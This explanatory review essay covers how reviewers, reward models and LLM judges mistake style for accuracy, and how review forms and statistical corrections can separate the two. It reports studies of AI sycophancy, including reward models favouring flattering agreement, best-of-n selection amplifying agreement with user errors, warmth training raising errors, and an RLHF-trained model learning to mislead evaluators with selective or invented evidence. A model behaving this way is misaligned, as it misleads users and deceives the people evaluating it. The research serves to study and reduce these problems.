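Zhang and colleagues examined how reward models handle disagreement between annotators. They trained several models on the two sets of preference data, using either the majority verdicts or every annotator's verdict, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each set. One model, which rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, and 1.34 points apart when some strongly preferred one answer and some the other.

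A reward model that detected disagreement among annotators would give similar rewards to the two answers in a disputed pair. Zhang and colleagues measured how well a small reward gap identified the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, using a statistic where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's verdict. Models that predicted a spread of opinion for each answer scored up to 0.65, so some of the disagreement could be learned.

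Ties are closer to the case of two correct answers that differ in tone. When most annotators had called a pair a tie, Skywork, a leading reward model of the time, gave the answer it scored higher a 76% chance of winning on average, compared with 84% when annotators had agreed on a winner. A developer who trains on these rewards will push a model towards one of two answers that most annotators thought equally good.

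LLM judges have a similar problem, which affects public rankings. In one dataset, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner about as often when annotators were split (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). This can penalise a reasonable policy, such as asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request. The researchers looked at the 50 prompts in WildBench, a public benchmark, that seemed most likely to divide people. In six cases, a model had asked for clarification instead of answering, and it lost five of them. Six cases are very few, but a separate comparison on ambiguous requests gave a similar result. Answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while requests for clarification averaged 6.94.

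### The styles that reward models favour

A reward model may favour lists because the people it learned from like them, or it may favour them much more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's for five features common in AI writing: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate it. They then had the exaggerated versions rewritten without the feature, so that both answers in each pair had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature.

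Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers also tested three LLM judges and four reward models, all four trained on the same preference dataset. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. The rate was over 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists. The LLM judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

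Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. People slightly disliked these features overall, and the reward models clearly favoured them.

The training data offers a partial explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one answer had list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Those choices may have been sensible, since an answer with technical terms may come from a better model or contain more information. But training can't easily separate a preference for the terms from a preference for the information. When the researchers added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was the rejected one, the reward models'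 preference for jargon and vagueness fell sharply, which supports the idea that the preference came from the data.

Some of the 39.4% is probably noise, because a different three people could easily reach a different majority verdict on a close pair. Not all five features are matters of style. Vagueness and heavy jargon can be faults of substance, so the reward models' errors on those pairs are worse than a difference in taste. The researchers didn't deliberately pair correct answers with wrong ones, so their results don't show that style can outweigh accuracy.

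In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. In one experiment, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer, and the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. A hedged correct answer is still better than a confident wrong one, even though it is reasonable to reward a hedge somewhat less.

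The same researchers took school mathematics problems and had a model pad the correct solutions from about 171 words to 477 without changing the result. An older reward model favoured the padded solutions. Several newer ones did the opposite and more often scored a shorter wrong solution above the padded correct one. The developers of the newer models had selected training data to remove the old preference for length, and seem to have created a bias against it.

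These two experiments are the clearest evidence that wording can make a reward model reject a correct answer. They don't show where the bias came from, because Fein and colleagues tested finished reward models and not the reviewers whose choices had trained them. Developers can check for the problem with RM-Bench, a public benchmark that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes. It has correct and wrong answers to the same prompt, each in three styles that differ in length and formatting. In the hard part, the wrong answer is always longer or more heavily formatted. A reward model that relies on length and formatting will do badly there but well on the easy part, where the correct answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one.

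### An audit of preference labels

High agreement with human choices doesn't prove that a judge has checked the content. *A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset in which people watched a video clip and chose the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in it. The descriptions came from seven AI systems, with two different systems in each pair.

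The researchers built a simple statistical predictor that used only the length of each description and which system had written it. On 1,625 pairs, it scored 65.8 out of 100 for predicting people's choices. A trained judge given the video, the sound and both descriptions scored 66.8, and one given only the text scored 66.5. The video evidently added little, even though checking whether a description fits a clip requires watching it.

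The trained judges weren't told which system had written each description, but a basic classifier identified the system from the wording 99.5% of the time.

The systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, and some systems may be better at describing emotions. A predictor that always picks the better system will often be right, so its accuracy doesn't show that people chose by style. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude only that a judge can reach these scores without comparing either description with the video.

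Trained judges may reject a good answer when it comes from a system with a poor record. In 552 pairs, people had preferred the description from the system that usually did worse, but the trained judges sided with the usual winner in 63% to 80% of them. Some of the human labels may be mistakes, since only one person judged each pair, but a judge that checked the video should have agreed with people more often. The audit covers one unusual task, and reward models for ordinary questions may behave differently.

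### Evidence against a strong style effect

Not every test finds that reward models depend on style. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can identify the answer that suits a particular user's stated needs. The two answers in each pair have similar wording, and a classifier trained only on style features identified the better one at most 65% of the time. The reward models mostly made the same choices after the researchers paraphrased the answers. So reward models can respond to content, at least when style gives them little help, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they would choose a polished wrong answer over a plain correct one.

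*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found almost no relation between tone and people's choices. The correlation with being chosen was about 0.02 for positive sentiment and −0.01 for markers of politeness, which suggests that annotators don't generally reward pleasantries. But opposite tastes, such as those of the annotators who disagreed about friendliness, cancel out in an average, so one team can have strong preferences even when the correlation across the whole dataset is near zero. If everyone who approves replies at the shop likes greetings, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to give higher scores to replies with greetings.

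### From rewards to a model's mistakes

These studies cover separate steps between a reviewer's choice and a model's error, so the claim that rejecting correct answers makes a model less accurate is partly inference. To show it, a researcher would have to identify those rejections, train one model with them and another without, and count each model's mistakes, which none of these studies does.

In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, ratings of answers' assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, so training on quality ratings might well make a model more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. But Llama 2 differed from them in other ways, including its size and training data, and one of the other models had also learned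 from preference scores, by a different method. The researchers call the evidence preliminary. A fair test would compare models trained from the same base model.

A preference can also build up when developers repeat the training. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) sets out to improve a method in which a model writes new answers in each round, an automatic scorer picks the winners, and the model trains on those. Under that method, the mix of qualities that the model favoured, such as clarity, format or tone, drifted further from the starting mix with each round. No person reviews the later answers, so a preference in the original choices can grow without anyone expressing it again. The study used GPT-4o to infer which qualities were present, so the measured drift depends partly on how accurate those inferences were.

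Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and produced 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. On the questions where the agreeing replies had scored higher, this selection made the model agree with the mistake more often, and the effect grew with the number of replies to choose from. On the other questions, it made the model more accurate.

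This comes close to tracing errors back to reviewers, but it doesn't show why the reviewers chose as they did. A reviewer might reject a correction because it sounds unkind, or because they share the user's mistake and think the correction is false. Both rejections would push the reward in the same direction, but only the first would be driven by a preference about manner.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training on approval affects accuracy. They trained a small model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model based on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers on the site Chatbot Arena. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. They approved 9.4 percentage points more of the answers after training, although the model had barely become more accurate. On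 questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, approval rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

This rise in false acceptance shows that training on approval can raise an acceptance rate without raising accuracy, as the formula allows, but it doesn't show that anyone had rejected correct answers. The model was also very small by current standards, and the time limit made errors easy to miss.

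### Training for warmth

The best evidence that a change of style can itself cause mistakes comes from an Oxford Internet Institute study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers told GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies.

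The original models answered 4% to 35% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. It reached 11.9 points when the user also mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold versions did about as well as the originals or better, with between 3 points more errors and 13 points fewer. The warm models hadn't generally forgotten facts, since they did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their shorter replies didn't explain the increase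 in errors either, because it was still 7 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and avoiding disagreement often go together in human writing, so a model that learns one picks up the other. They also suggest that human raters may reward warmth over correctness, but they didn't test this. Their experiment used no reviewers, rejections or reward model. The models they tested are now well behind the best. Developers who train for warmth and accuracy together might avoid the problem.

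The method still resembles what a company could easily do with its reviewers' edits. Suppose the shoe shop's employees make every correct but blunt draft friendlier without changing the deadline, and the shop trains its next model on the results. Every example would be accurate, as the researchers intended theirs to be, but the model could still become more likely to agree when a customer writes "I'm having an awful week, and I'm sure I have 60 days to return these." The shop could miss this change if it tested the new model only on plain questions about the returns policy.

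## Review procedures that ask about accuracy and style separately

The shoe shop could record separate verdicts on each reply's accuracy and style. But an employee who dislikes a blunt reply may still mark it down on both. Stronger procedures require the reviewer to check claims before giving a verdict, name a specific error, or judge the facts without seeing the original wording. These procedures take more time, and some can introduce new mistakes.

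### Separate scales on one form

Wu and Aji found that crowd workers preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones. They then replaced their single question with three, asking judges which of two answers was more accurate, which was more helpful and which had better language. Judges could also call a tie. Accuracy covered facts and logic, and language included tone.

The crowd workers' accuracy ratings still had little to do with accuracy. Among short answers, they rated correct ones at 963 and ones with several major errors at 955, on a scale where the average is 1000. The experts, by contrast, rated the same answers at 1040 and 787. But even the experts gave short correct answers with faulty grammar a lower accuracy rating (898) than long answers with major errors (963).

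GPT-4 improved much more, especially when it judged accuracy in a prompt of its own.

| Kind of answer | One overall verdict | Accuracy, in one prompt with helpfulness and language | Accuracy, in its own prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1096 | 1146 | 1158 |
| Correct with faulty grammar, long | 771 | 911 | 1018 |
| Correct with faulty grammar, short | 582 | 761 | 908 |
| Several major errors, long | 861 | 805 | 794 |

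With an accuracy scale added to a shared prompt, GPT-4 rated the long ungrammatical answers, but not the short ones, above the long wrong answers. With a separate prompt for accuracy, it rated both above the wrong answers. It still penalised language errors somewhat, since long correct answers without them scored higher, at 1200. The human judges saw all three questions on one page, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also do better with a page about accuracy alone.

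Experts can give different scores for facts and presentation on the same form. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), former management consultants scored 210 AI-written reports from 0 to 3 on five criteria. Scores for data accuracy and format correlated at 0.45, the lowest of any pair. Some correlation is reasonable, because a system that fails to open a file will probably get both the numbers and the tables wrong.

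A review can score accuracy and style separately and still combine them into a single verdict. Asthana and colleagues accepted a report if it had no zeros, averaged at least 2.5 on the five criteria and passed at least 80% of a set of yes-or-no checks. A report with 1 for data and 3 for everything else averages 2.6, so good presentation can make up for poor facts, while a report with perfect facts fails if it gets a 0 for format. That may suit consultants, who can't give a client an unusable document, but a company that wants to know how often its system is right needs to keep the accuracy score separate.

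Adding more scales isn't a solution either. Kamoda and colleagues found that having many scales often confuses reviewers, and Asthana and colleagues cut their own list to five, partly to make the work easier.

### Yes-or-no rubrics

A rubric breaks the review into written criteria, and the reviewer passes or fails the answer on each. This avoids disagreements about what a score of 4 means on a rating scale.

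Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, used a seven-item rubric to test a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The AI system answered each question twice, once from a web search and once from an archive of expert-written articles. Five reviewers made 551 evaluations of 449 answers. The reviewers were social science students with a background in European affairs, though the researchers call them experts.

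The table gives the pass rates for six criteria. The two kinds of answer didn't clearly differ on the seventh, the relevance of the sources. Agreement is measured with Gwet's AC1, which works better than kappa when most verdicts are the same. It is based on only 82 answers that more than one person reviewed.

| Criterion | Web search | Archive | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 91.5% | 48.5% | 0.39 |
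| Factually accurate | 80.7% | 71.0% | 0.61 |
| Free of hallucinations | 88.8% | 80.8% | 0.66 |
| Appropriate scope | 92.8% | 82.3% | 0.83 |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 78.9% | 85.4% | 0.69 |
| Publishable with only minor edits | 67.3% | 52.4% | 0.29 |

A single verdict would hide the gap between accuracy and publishability. If reviewers passed web answers for accuracy in 80.7% of evaluations and as publishable in 67.3%, they must have judged an answer accurate but not publishable in at least 13%. For archive answers, the figure is at least 19%.

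Reviewers may have had reasons other than taste for these judgments. They could also flag individual sources as unfit, and they called 47% of web answers with a flagged source publishable, compared with 81% of those without one. Many archive answers said only that the archive didn't contain enough information. Reviewers agreed least about whether an answer was publishable, perhaps because that judgment covers poor sources and missing information as well as any dislike of the wording.

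The accuracy criterion wasn't fully separate either. Overall, 71% of archive answers passed it, but 89% passed when they answered the question, which implies that only about 54% passed when they didn't. Yet 87% of those non-answers contained a disclaimer about missing information. Some may have included real mistakes, or wrongly said that the archive had nothing. But reviewers probably also marked some honest disclaimers as inaccurate because they were unhelpful. Crowd workers, also using a yes-or-no form, did something similar when Hosking and colleagues showed them answers to the wrong question.

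### Checking each claim against a source

A rubric still lets the reviewer judge accuracy from an overall impression. In claim-by-claim checking, the reviewer divides the answer into statements, looks for a passage in a trusted source that supports or contradicts each one, and only then decides whether the answer is accurate.

*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) shows why reviewers should give the overall verdict last. The researchers studied four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source document. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, but the researchers suspected that people accept a summary when most of it is right. If two of three sentences are supported, for example, the strict score is 0 but the average is 0.67, which may feel like a pass.

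Five language models each checked every sentence. The human labels matched the average more closely than the strict score with all five models in two collections, and with three of the five in the other two.

The models could have been wrong, so an annotator reread a sample of summaries that people had called faithful. Of the 78 sentences in them that all five models had flagged, 61 were unsupported. Some of these were stray website text that would mislead nobody, but others gave wrong names or described events that the source didn't mention.

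This is evidence of false acceptance. Claim checking should also reduce false rejections, because an employee who calls "You have 30 days from delivery" inaccurate has to say which part contradicts the returns policy. The experiments on claim checking don't test this directly, but they show that reviewers' scores become more consistent.

In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had freelancers evaluate 120 summaries of stories and biomedical articles, with three people judging each. Some rated how faithful a whole summary was. Others judged whether each clause was faithful, yes or no, and the summary's score was the share of clauses that passed. On a 100-point scale, the typical spread between reviewers was 14.0 points for whole-summary ratings and 7.8 for clause-by-clause scores. Part of this improvement may be arithmetic, since averaging many yes-or-no verdicts makes extreme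 scores less likely.

Averaging the clauses also brings back the problem that Zhang and colleagues describe. A summary with one false clause out of 20 scores 95, even if that clause gives a fatal dose. To use this method on replies to customers, the shop would need a rule to fail any reply containing a false claim that matters to the customer.

Krishna and colleagues found that checking a random half of the clauses put summaries in nearly the same order as checking all of them. This saves work when comparing two systems, but if a single reply contains one wrong claim, it would miss the mistake half the time. They also found that automatically highlighting the source sentences that seem to match each clause helped only when the summary was mostly correct or copied the source closely, so highlighting may be least useful when reviewers need it most.

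The reviewer also has to decide what counts as one claim. *QAPyramid* (2024) warns that annotators divide the same text differently, which makes the results harder to reproduce. "You have 30 days from delivery" could be one claim or two, with the length of the period and its start counted separately. How the reviewer divides the text can change a percentage score, but it doesn't affect a rule that every claim must be right.

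A bigger weakness is that the method checks only what the answer includes. The shoe reply would pass even if the customer bought her shoes in a sale and has only 14 days to return them, because both its claims match the shop's general rule. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) describes a check for omissions, in which annotators list the points in a reference summary and look for each one in the AI's version. The shop could list the points that every reply about returns must cover, including exceptions that apply to the customer.

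### Naming the error and its severity

Translation reviewers often use an error typology, a list of error types with penalties for severity. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, a reviewer marks the faulty passage, picks an error type such as mistranslation or omission, and rates the error's severity. A preferential change carries no penalty under the weights described earlier.

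The penalties need separate totals for accuracy and style. Under those weights, ten clumsy phrases add as much to a reply's penalty as the wrong deadline does, so the shop can't tell from a single total which problem the reply has.

Reviewers can also relabel a matter of taste as an error. A reviewer who can't deduct anything for "too blunt" may enter "inappropriate register, minor" instead. Requiring a reference to the style guide makes this harder, but only if the guide is specific, because a rule like "Be friendly" would justify nearly any complaint. Even the two experienced translators who classified students' changes to GPT-5's French disagreed about which edits were necessary.

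Leaving subjective categories off the list also has a drawback. Hosking and colleagues based their ten error types partly on earlier research, but dropped qualities they thought too subjective, such as how easy an answer is to understand. A reviewer using such a list would have no obvious place to report that "The rescission window lapses 30 days post-fulfilment" is useless to most customers. They might pass the answer, or record the complaint under the wrong heading, such as factual error.

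### Different reviewers for facts and style

A shop could have one employee check the AI's replies against the returns policy and another check them against the style guide. Each would see only their own review questions, and the style reviewer couldn't change the accuracy verdict.

Asking about accuracy and style separately lets the shop choose reviewers who suit each task. Wu and Aji's experts were much better than crowd workers at separating correct answers from wrong ones, so accuracy should be reviewed by someone who can check the facts. The best judge of tone may be someone who knows the readers. In the Dutch cancer study, patients rated the tone of the advice higher than the specialists did, although the two groups rated different messages.

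Having different reviewers rate accuracy and style stops the style score from directly changing the accuracy score, but the fact-checker still reads the answer's tone and can be influenced by it. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers missed more factual mistakes in assertive answers, even though a separate group rated overall quality.

Both reviewers can also miss some problems. The fact-checker may treat "usually about 30 days" as a matter of tone, while the style reviewer assumes that somebody has checked it. The style reviewer may also add that phrase after the reply has passed the fact check. Any edit that changes a number, a condition or a degree of certainty therefore has to go back to the fact-checker, which adds to the work of having two people read every reply.

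### Rewriting answers in one neutral style

The shop could keep tone from influencing the fact check by having a language model rewrite every reply as a plain list of statements. The fact-checker would see only the list, but the verdict would apply to the original reply. A style reviewer would read the original separately.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) supports this indirectly, because it concerns LLM judges and languages, not people and tone. The researchers had seven models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to multiple-choice questions, with one answer in English and the other in another language. A fair judge would do equally well whichever language the correct answer was in. When the question was in English, most of the models did better if the correct answer was also in English, which means they were partly choosing answers because they were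 in English.

Putting both answers in the same language removes the judge's preference for one language over another, and writing both in a neutral style might remove its preference for a particular tone. This wouldn't make the judge reliable, though. When Zhou and colleagues gave models two answers in the same language, the models still judged less accurately in Swahili and Yoruba than in European languages.

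The main danger is that rewriting changes the content. A model told to write plainly might turn "You usually have about 30 days" into "The return period is 30 days". The fact-checker would then approve the correct rewrite, but the customer would receive the original. The model might also drop "from delivery" from a complete reply, and the fact-checker would wrongly fail it. GPT-5 made this kind of change when it produced more idiomatic French but dropped the word "European".

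A second person or model could compare each rewritten list with the original, but that checker would see the original tone. A list also hides problems that depend on presentation, such as an exception in the fourth paragraph that most customers won't reach. The method is therefore most useful for comparing systems with very different styles, where a consistent preference for one style matters more than an occasional rewriting error. For a single reply about shoes, checking it directly against the returns policy is quicker.

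### Question order, required reasons and training

It seems sensible to ask about accuracy first, before the reviewer has formed an opinion of the tone. *LMUnit* (2024) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this. Fifteen experienced annotators compared answers to 20 queries. When they simply picked the better answer, they agreed barely more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.04). When they first answered specific questions written for each query, kappa rose to 0.52. With a standard list of criteria, it fell between the two.

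But the annotators got extra questions, not the same questions in a different order, so the improvement may have come from the questions themselves. The annotators may also have agreed because they learned from the questions what to value. Hosking and colleagues report that priming affected their annotators, meaning that earlier material influenced later judgements, so order could well matter. The shop could test this by asking half its employees about accuracy first and the other half about style first.

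Many forms also require a reason. In the consulting benchmark, a second expert reviewed every set of scores and could change a score only by giving a one-line reason. This rule applied throughout, so the results don't show whether it prevented any changes based on taste. A reason in the reviewer's own words is weak protection, since the annotators sincerely defended answers they had rejected. Asking for the faulty passage and the source that contradicts it is more useful, because someone else can check both.

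Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, several examples and trained reviewers would reduce the influence of first impressions, but they didn't test this. Evidence from the studies described earlier is mixed. Agreement about correctness rose sharply as the HelpSteer2 researchers clarified their guidelines, but three psychiatrists who had trained together for 90 minutes still barely agreed. Neither study compared trained reviewers with untrained ones. Both measured agreement, which training could increase by making reviewers share a dislike of blunt replies.

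### A worked form for the shoe reply

The form below is an untested illustration that combines several of these procedures. Suppose Anna paid full price for her shoes, the AI system has drafted "You have 30 days from delivery", and the shop's style guide requires a greeting. The employee thinks the draft is too blunt.

| Step | What the employee records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claims | "30 days" matches the returns policy, and so does "from delivery" | Both correct |
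| 2. Omissions | Anna paid full price, so the 14-day limit for sale goods doesn't apply | Nothing missing |
| 3. Accuracy verdict | Correct; the employee saves this before seeing the style questions | Accuracy: pass |
| 4. Written standards | The draft has no greeting, which breaks the style guide | Style: one minor fault |
| 5. Effect on the reader | "Too blunt", but the employee can't name anything Anna would misunderstand or do differently | No fault |
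| 6. Preferred rewording | "Hi Anna, you've got 30 days from delivery, so there's plenty of time!" | Edit; neither score changes |

The shop can now count this draft as accurate even though the employee rewrote it. If Anna had bought the shoes in a sale, the draft would fail at step 2, and no change to the greeting would fix it. If the employee could show at step 5 that curt replies make customers phone the helpline, the draft would have a second fault but would still be accurate.

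Six steps are too many to complete for every one-line reply. The Icelandic reviewers, who also had to judge sources, earned about €10 per answer. The shop could use the form for every rejection and for a random sample of accepted replies. If it used the form only for rejections, it would miss wrong replies that employees had approved.

The employee's rewording also needs a check. "Hi Anna" adds the missing greeting, and "you've got" is a matter of taste, but "there's plenty of time" is a new claim that would make a correct reply wrong if the shoes arrived 28 days ago. The edited version therefore has to go back to step 1 before anyone sends it.

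## Statistical corrections for style and reviewer error

A shop can correct the totals from thousands of existing accept-or-reject verdicts, even though it can't go back and ask its employees for separate judgements of accuracy and style. To do this, it needs to find out how often employees accept replies it knows to be right and how often they accept replies it knows to be wrong. If the employees chose between pairs of replies, the shop can estimate how much length and formatting affected their choices. A developer who trains on the verdicts can also change how the reward model handles disagreement and style.

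### Calibration items

A calibration item is an answer the shop already knows to be right or wrong and mixes into the employees' normal work. Suppose the shop adds 100 correct and 100 wrong replies in system A's blunt style, and employees accept 70 of the correct ones and 30 of the wrong ones. The acceptance rates are a = 0.7 for correct replies and b = 0.3 for wrong ones.

If all of A's real replies were wrong, employees would accept about 30% of them, and if all were right, about 70%. They accept 66%, which is nine-tenths of the way from 30% to 70%, so about 90% of A's replies are right. With r as the observed acceptance rate:

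accuracy = (r − b) / (a − b)

This is the earlier formula for acceptance rates, solved for accuracy. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many have a disease, because tests miss some ill people and flag some healthy ones. A reviewer is like the test, and correctness is like the disease.

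The table applies the formula to the shop's two systems and compares it with two shortcuts.

| | System A (blunt) | System B (friendly) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed acceptance rate (r) | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Correct calibration items accepted (a) | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Wrong calibration items accepted (b) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Accuracy, (r − b) / (a − b)** | **0.90** | **0.80** |
| Shortcut: r / a | 0.94 | 0.87 |
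| Shortcut: same a (0.80) and b (0.30) for both | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Dividing only by *a* overstates the accuracy of both systems, because it accounts for the correct replies that employees rejected but not for the wrong ones they accepted. METR's adjustment for strict maintainers has the same limitation.

Using the same a and b for both systems is worse. It shifts and stretches both scores in the same way, so it can never change which system comes first, and here it doubles B's false lead from 12 points to 24. The shop therefore needs blunt calibration items to correct A's score and friendly ones to correct B's, and items written in a neutral style would be of little use.

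### A shared correction that reversed a comparison

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Two LLM judges marked the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table shows each method's estimate of Gemma 3's lead. A negative number means the method put Qwen 2.5 ahead.

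| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same a and b for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate a and b | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using separate judge error rates for each model removed most of the error, but the margins of error were too wide to be useful. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma 3's lead could have been anywhere from −64 to +53 points. Mistral Large accepted Gemma 3's correct answers only about 9 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, while the gap for Qwen's answers was 38 points.

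An alternative, PPI++, starts with the share of correct answers in a checked sample and adjusts it using the judge's other verdicts. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less informative. PPI++ got the direction of the lead right but overstated its size.

Fiedler recommends reporting a − b for each system, and the difference between systems, before trusting any correction. But a small difference isn't enough to make a shared correction reliable. On mathematics questions, where the two models were nearly tied and the judges treated them more alike, the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 6 to 9 points. The study doesn't establish why the judges treated the two models differently, so style is only one possible cause.

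### How many calibration items the shop needs

The correction divides by a − b, which magnifies every error in the measured rates. Because a − b is 0.4, a 4-point error in r puts the estimate for system A off by 10 points. If a − b were 0.1, the same error would put the estimate off by 40. If employees accepted right and wrong replies equally often, the acceptance rate would contain no information about accuracy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore assumes that a is greater than b.

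Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty. With p as the estimated accuracy, n as the number of real replies, and m₁ and m₀ as the numbers of correct and wrong calibration items:

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + p² × a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × b(1 − b)/m₀] / (a − b)²

The margin of error is about twice the square root of this. With 1,000 real replies and 100 calibration items of each kind, it is about 22 percentage points either way for system A and 9 for system B, so the shop couldn't tell which system was more accurate, even after 400 calibration items.

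Most of A's uncertainty comes from *a*, because most of A's replies are correct. Using 150 correct items and 50 wrong ones would cut the margin to about 18 points. Lee and colleagues propose a rule for choosing this split after a small pilot. In one of their examples, about 200 items are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but the estimated accuracy there is zero, so the interval can extend only upwards.

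The shop could do much better by having someone check the facts in 200 of A's real replies, chosen at random. If 180 were correct, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. Lee and colleagues compare this direct checking with using human effort to calibrate a judge. Suppose the judge is equally good at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. By their formula, it must be right more than about 85% of the time before calibration can beat direct checking, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. At 90%, calibration wins only if between 17% and 83% of the answers are correct. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though one was on an easier benchmark.

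The shop could reuse a large set of calibration items for months as the system improves, because the correction still works if the share of correct replies changes. But if the shop softens the system's tone, employees will probably accept a larger share of its correct replies, and the shop will have to measure that share, a, again.

### Where the correction fails

The calibration items have to resemble real replies in difficulty as well as style, and employees mustn't recognise them. If the shop planted mistakes so obvious that employees accepted only 10% of them, while still accepting 30% of real mistakes, the formula would give 93% for A's accuracy. It is safer to use mistakes from old replies than to invent them.

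One system's replies can also vary in style. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score, and then combining them. This needs enough calibration items in every group, so the margins of error grow again.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from scientific peer reviews were similar. They measured its error rates on 164 pairs and used them to correct estimates from 65,704 pairs, which assumes that the rates were the same throughout. Random error can push a corrected estimate below 0% or above 100%, so they set any negative estimate to zero.

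A statistical correction cannot recover the errors missed by a reviewer who never reports any. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents in which an LLM judge flagged no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected estimate was zero or fewer.

Even a perfect correction applies only to totals. The shop would learn that about 79% (270 of 340) of the replies it rejected from system A were correct, but not which ones, or whether employees had rejected them for their tone. So it couldn't use the result to remove bad examples from its training data.

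### Controlling for length and format

Style control estimates what reviewers would choose if two answers were equally long and similarly formatted. The analyst adds style to the Bradley-Terry model of pairwise choices:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + w × z))

Here s_A and s_B are the two systems' strengths, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and w is how strongly that difference affects choices. The analyst estimates the strengths and w together by fitting the formula to all the recorded choices. If there are several style features, such as length and the number of headings, each has its own w and z.

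Suppose employees prefer system B's replies to system A's 60% of the time, and B's replies are three times as long. One way to measure the length difference is to divide it by the combined length, which gives (3 − 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.5. If the weight on length, w, is 1, length adds 0.5 to B's log-odds of winning. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, so B's strength is 0.09 below A's, and B would win about 48% of the time at equal length.

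The shop can estimate w only if the difference in length varies. If B's replies were always exactly three times as long as A's, the shop couldn't tell from the choices whether employees liked the length or something else about B.

Adding terms to a statistical model to control for confounding factors is standard practice. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues added one for length in AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an LLM judge. That August, LMSYS introduced style control on Chatbot Arena. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) describes the method, which controls for length and for the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially in the rankings.

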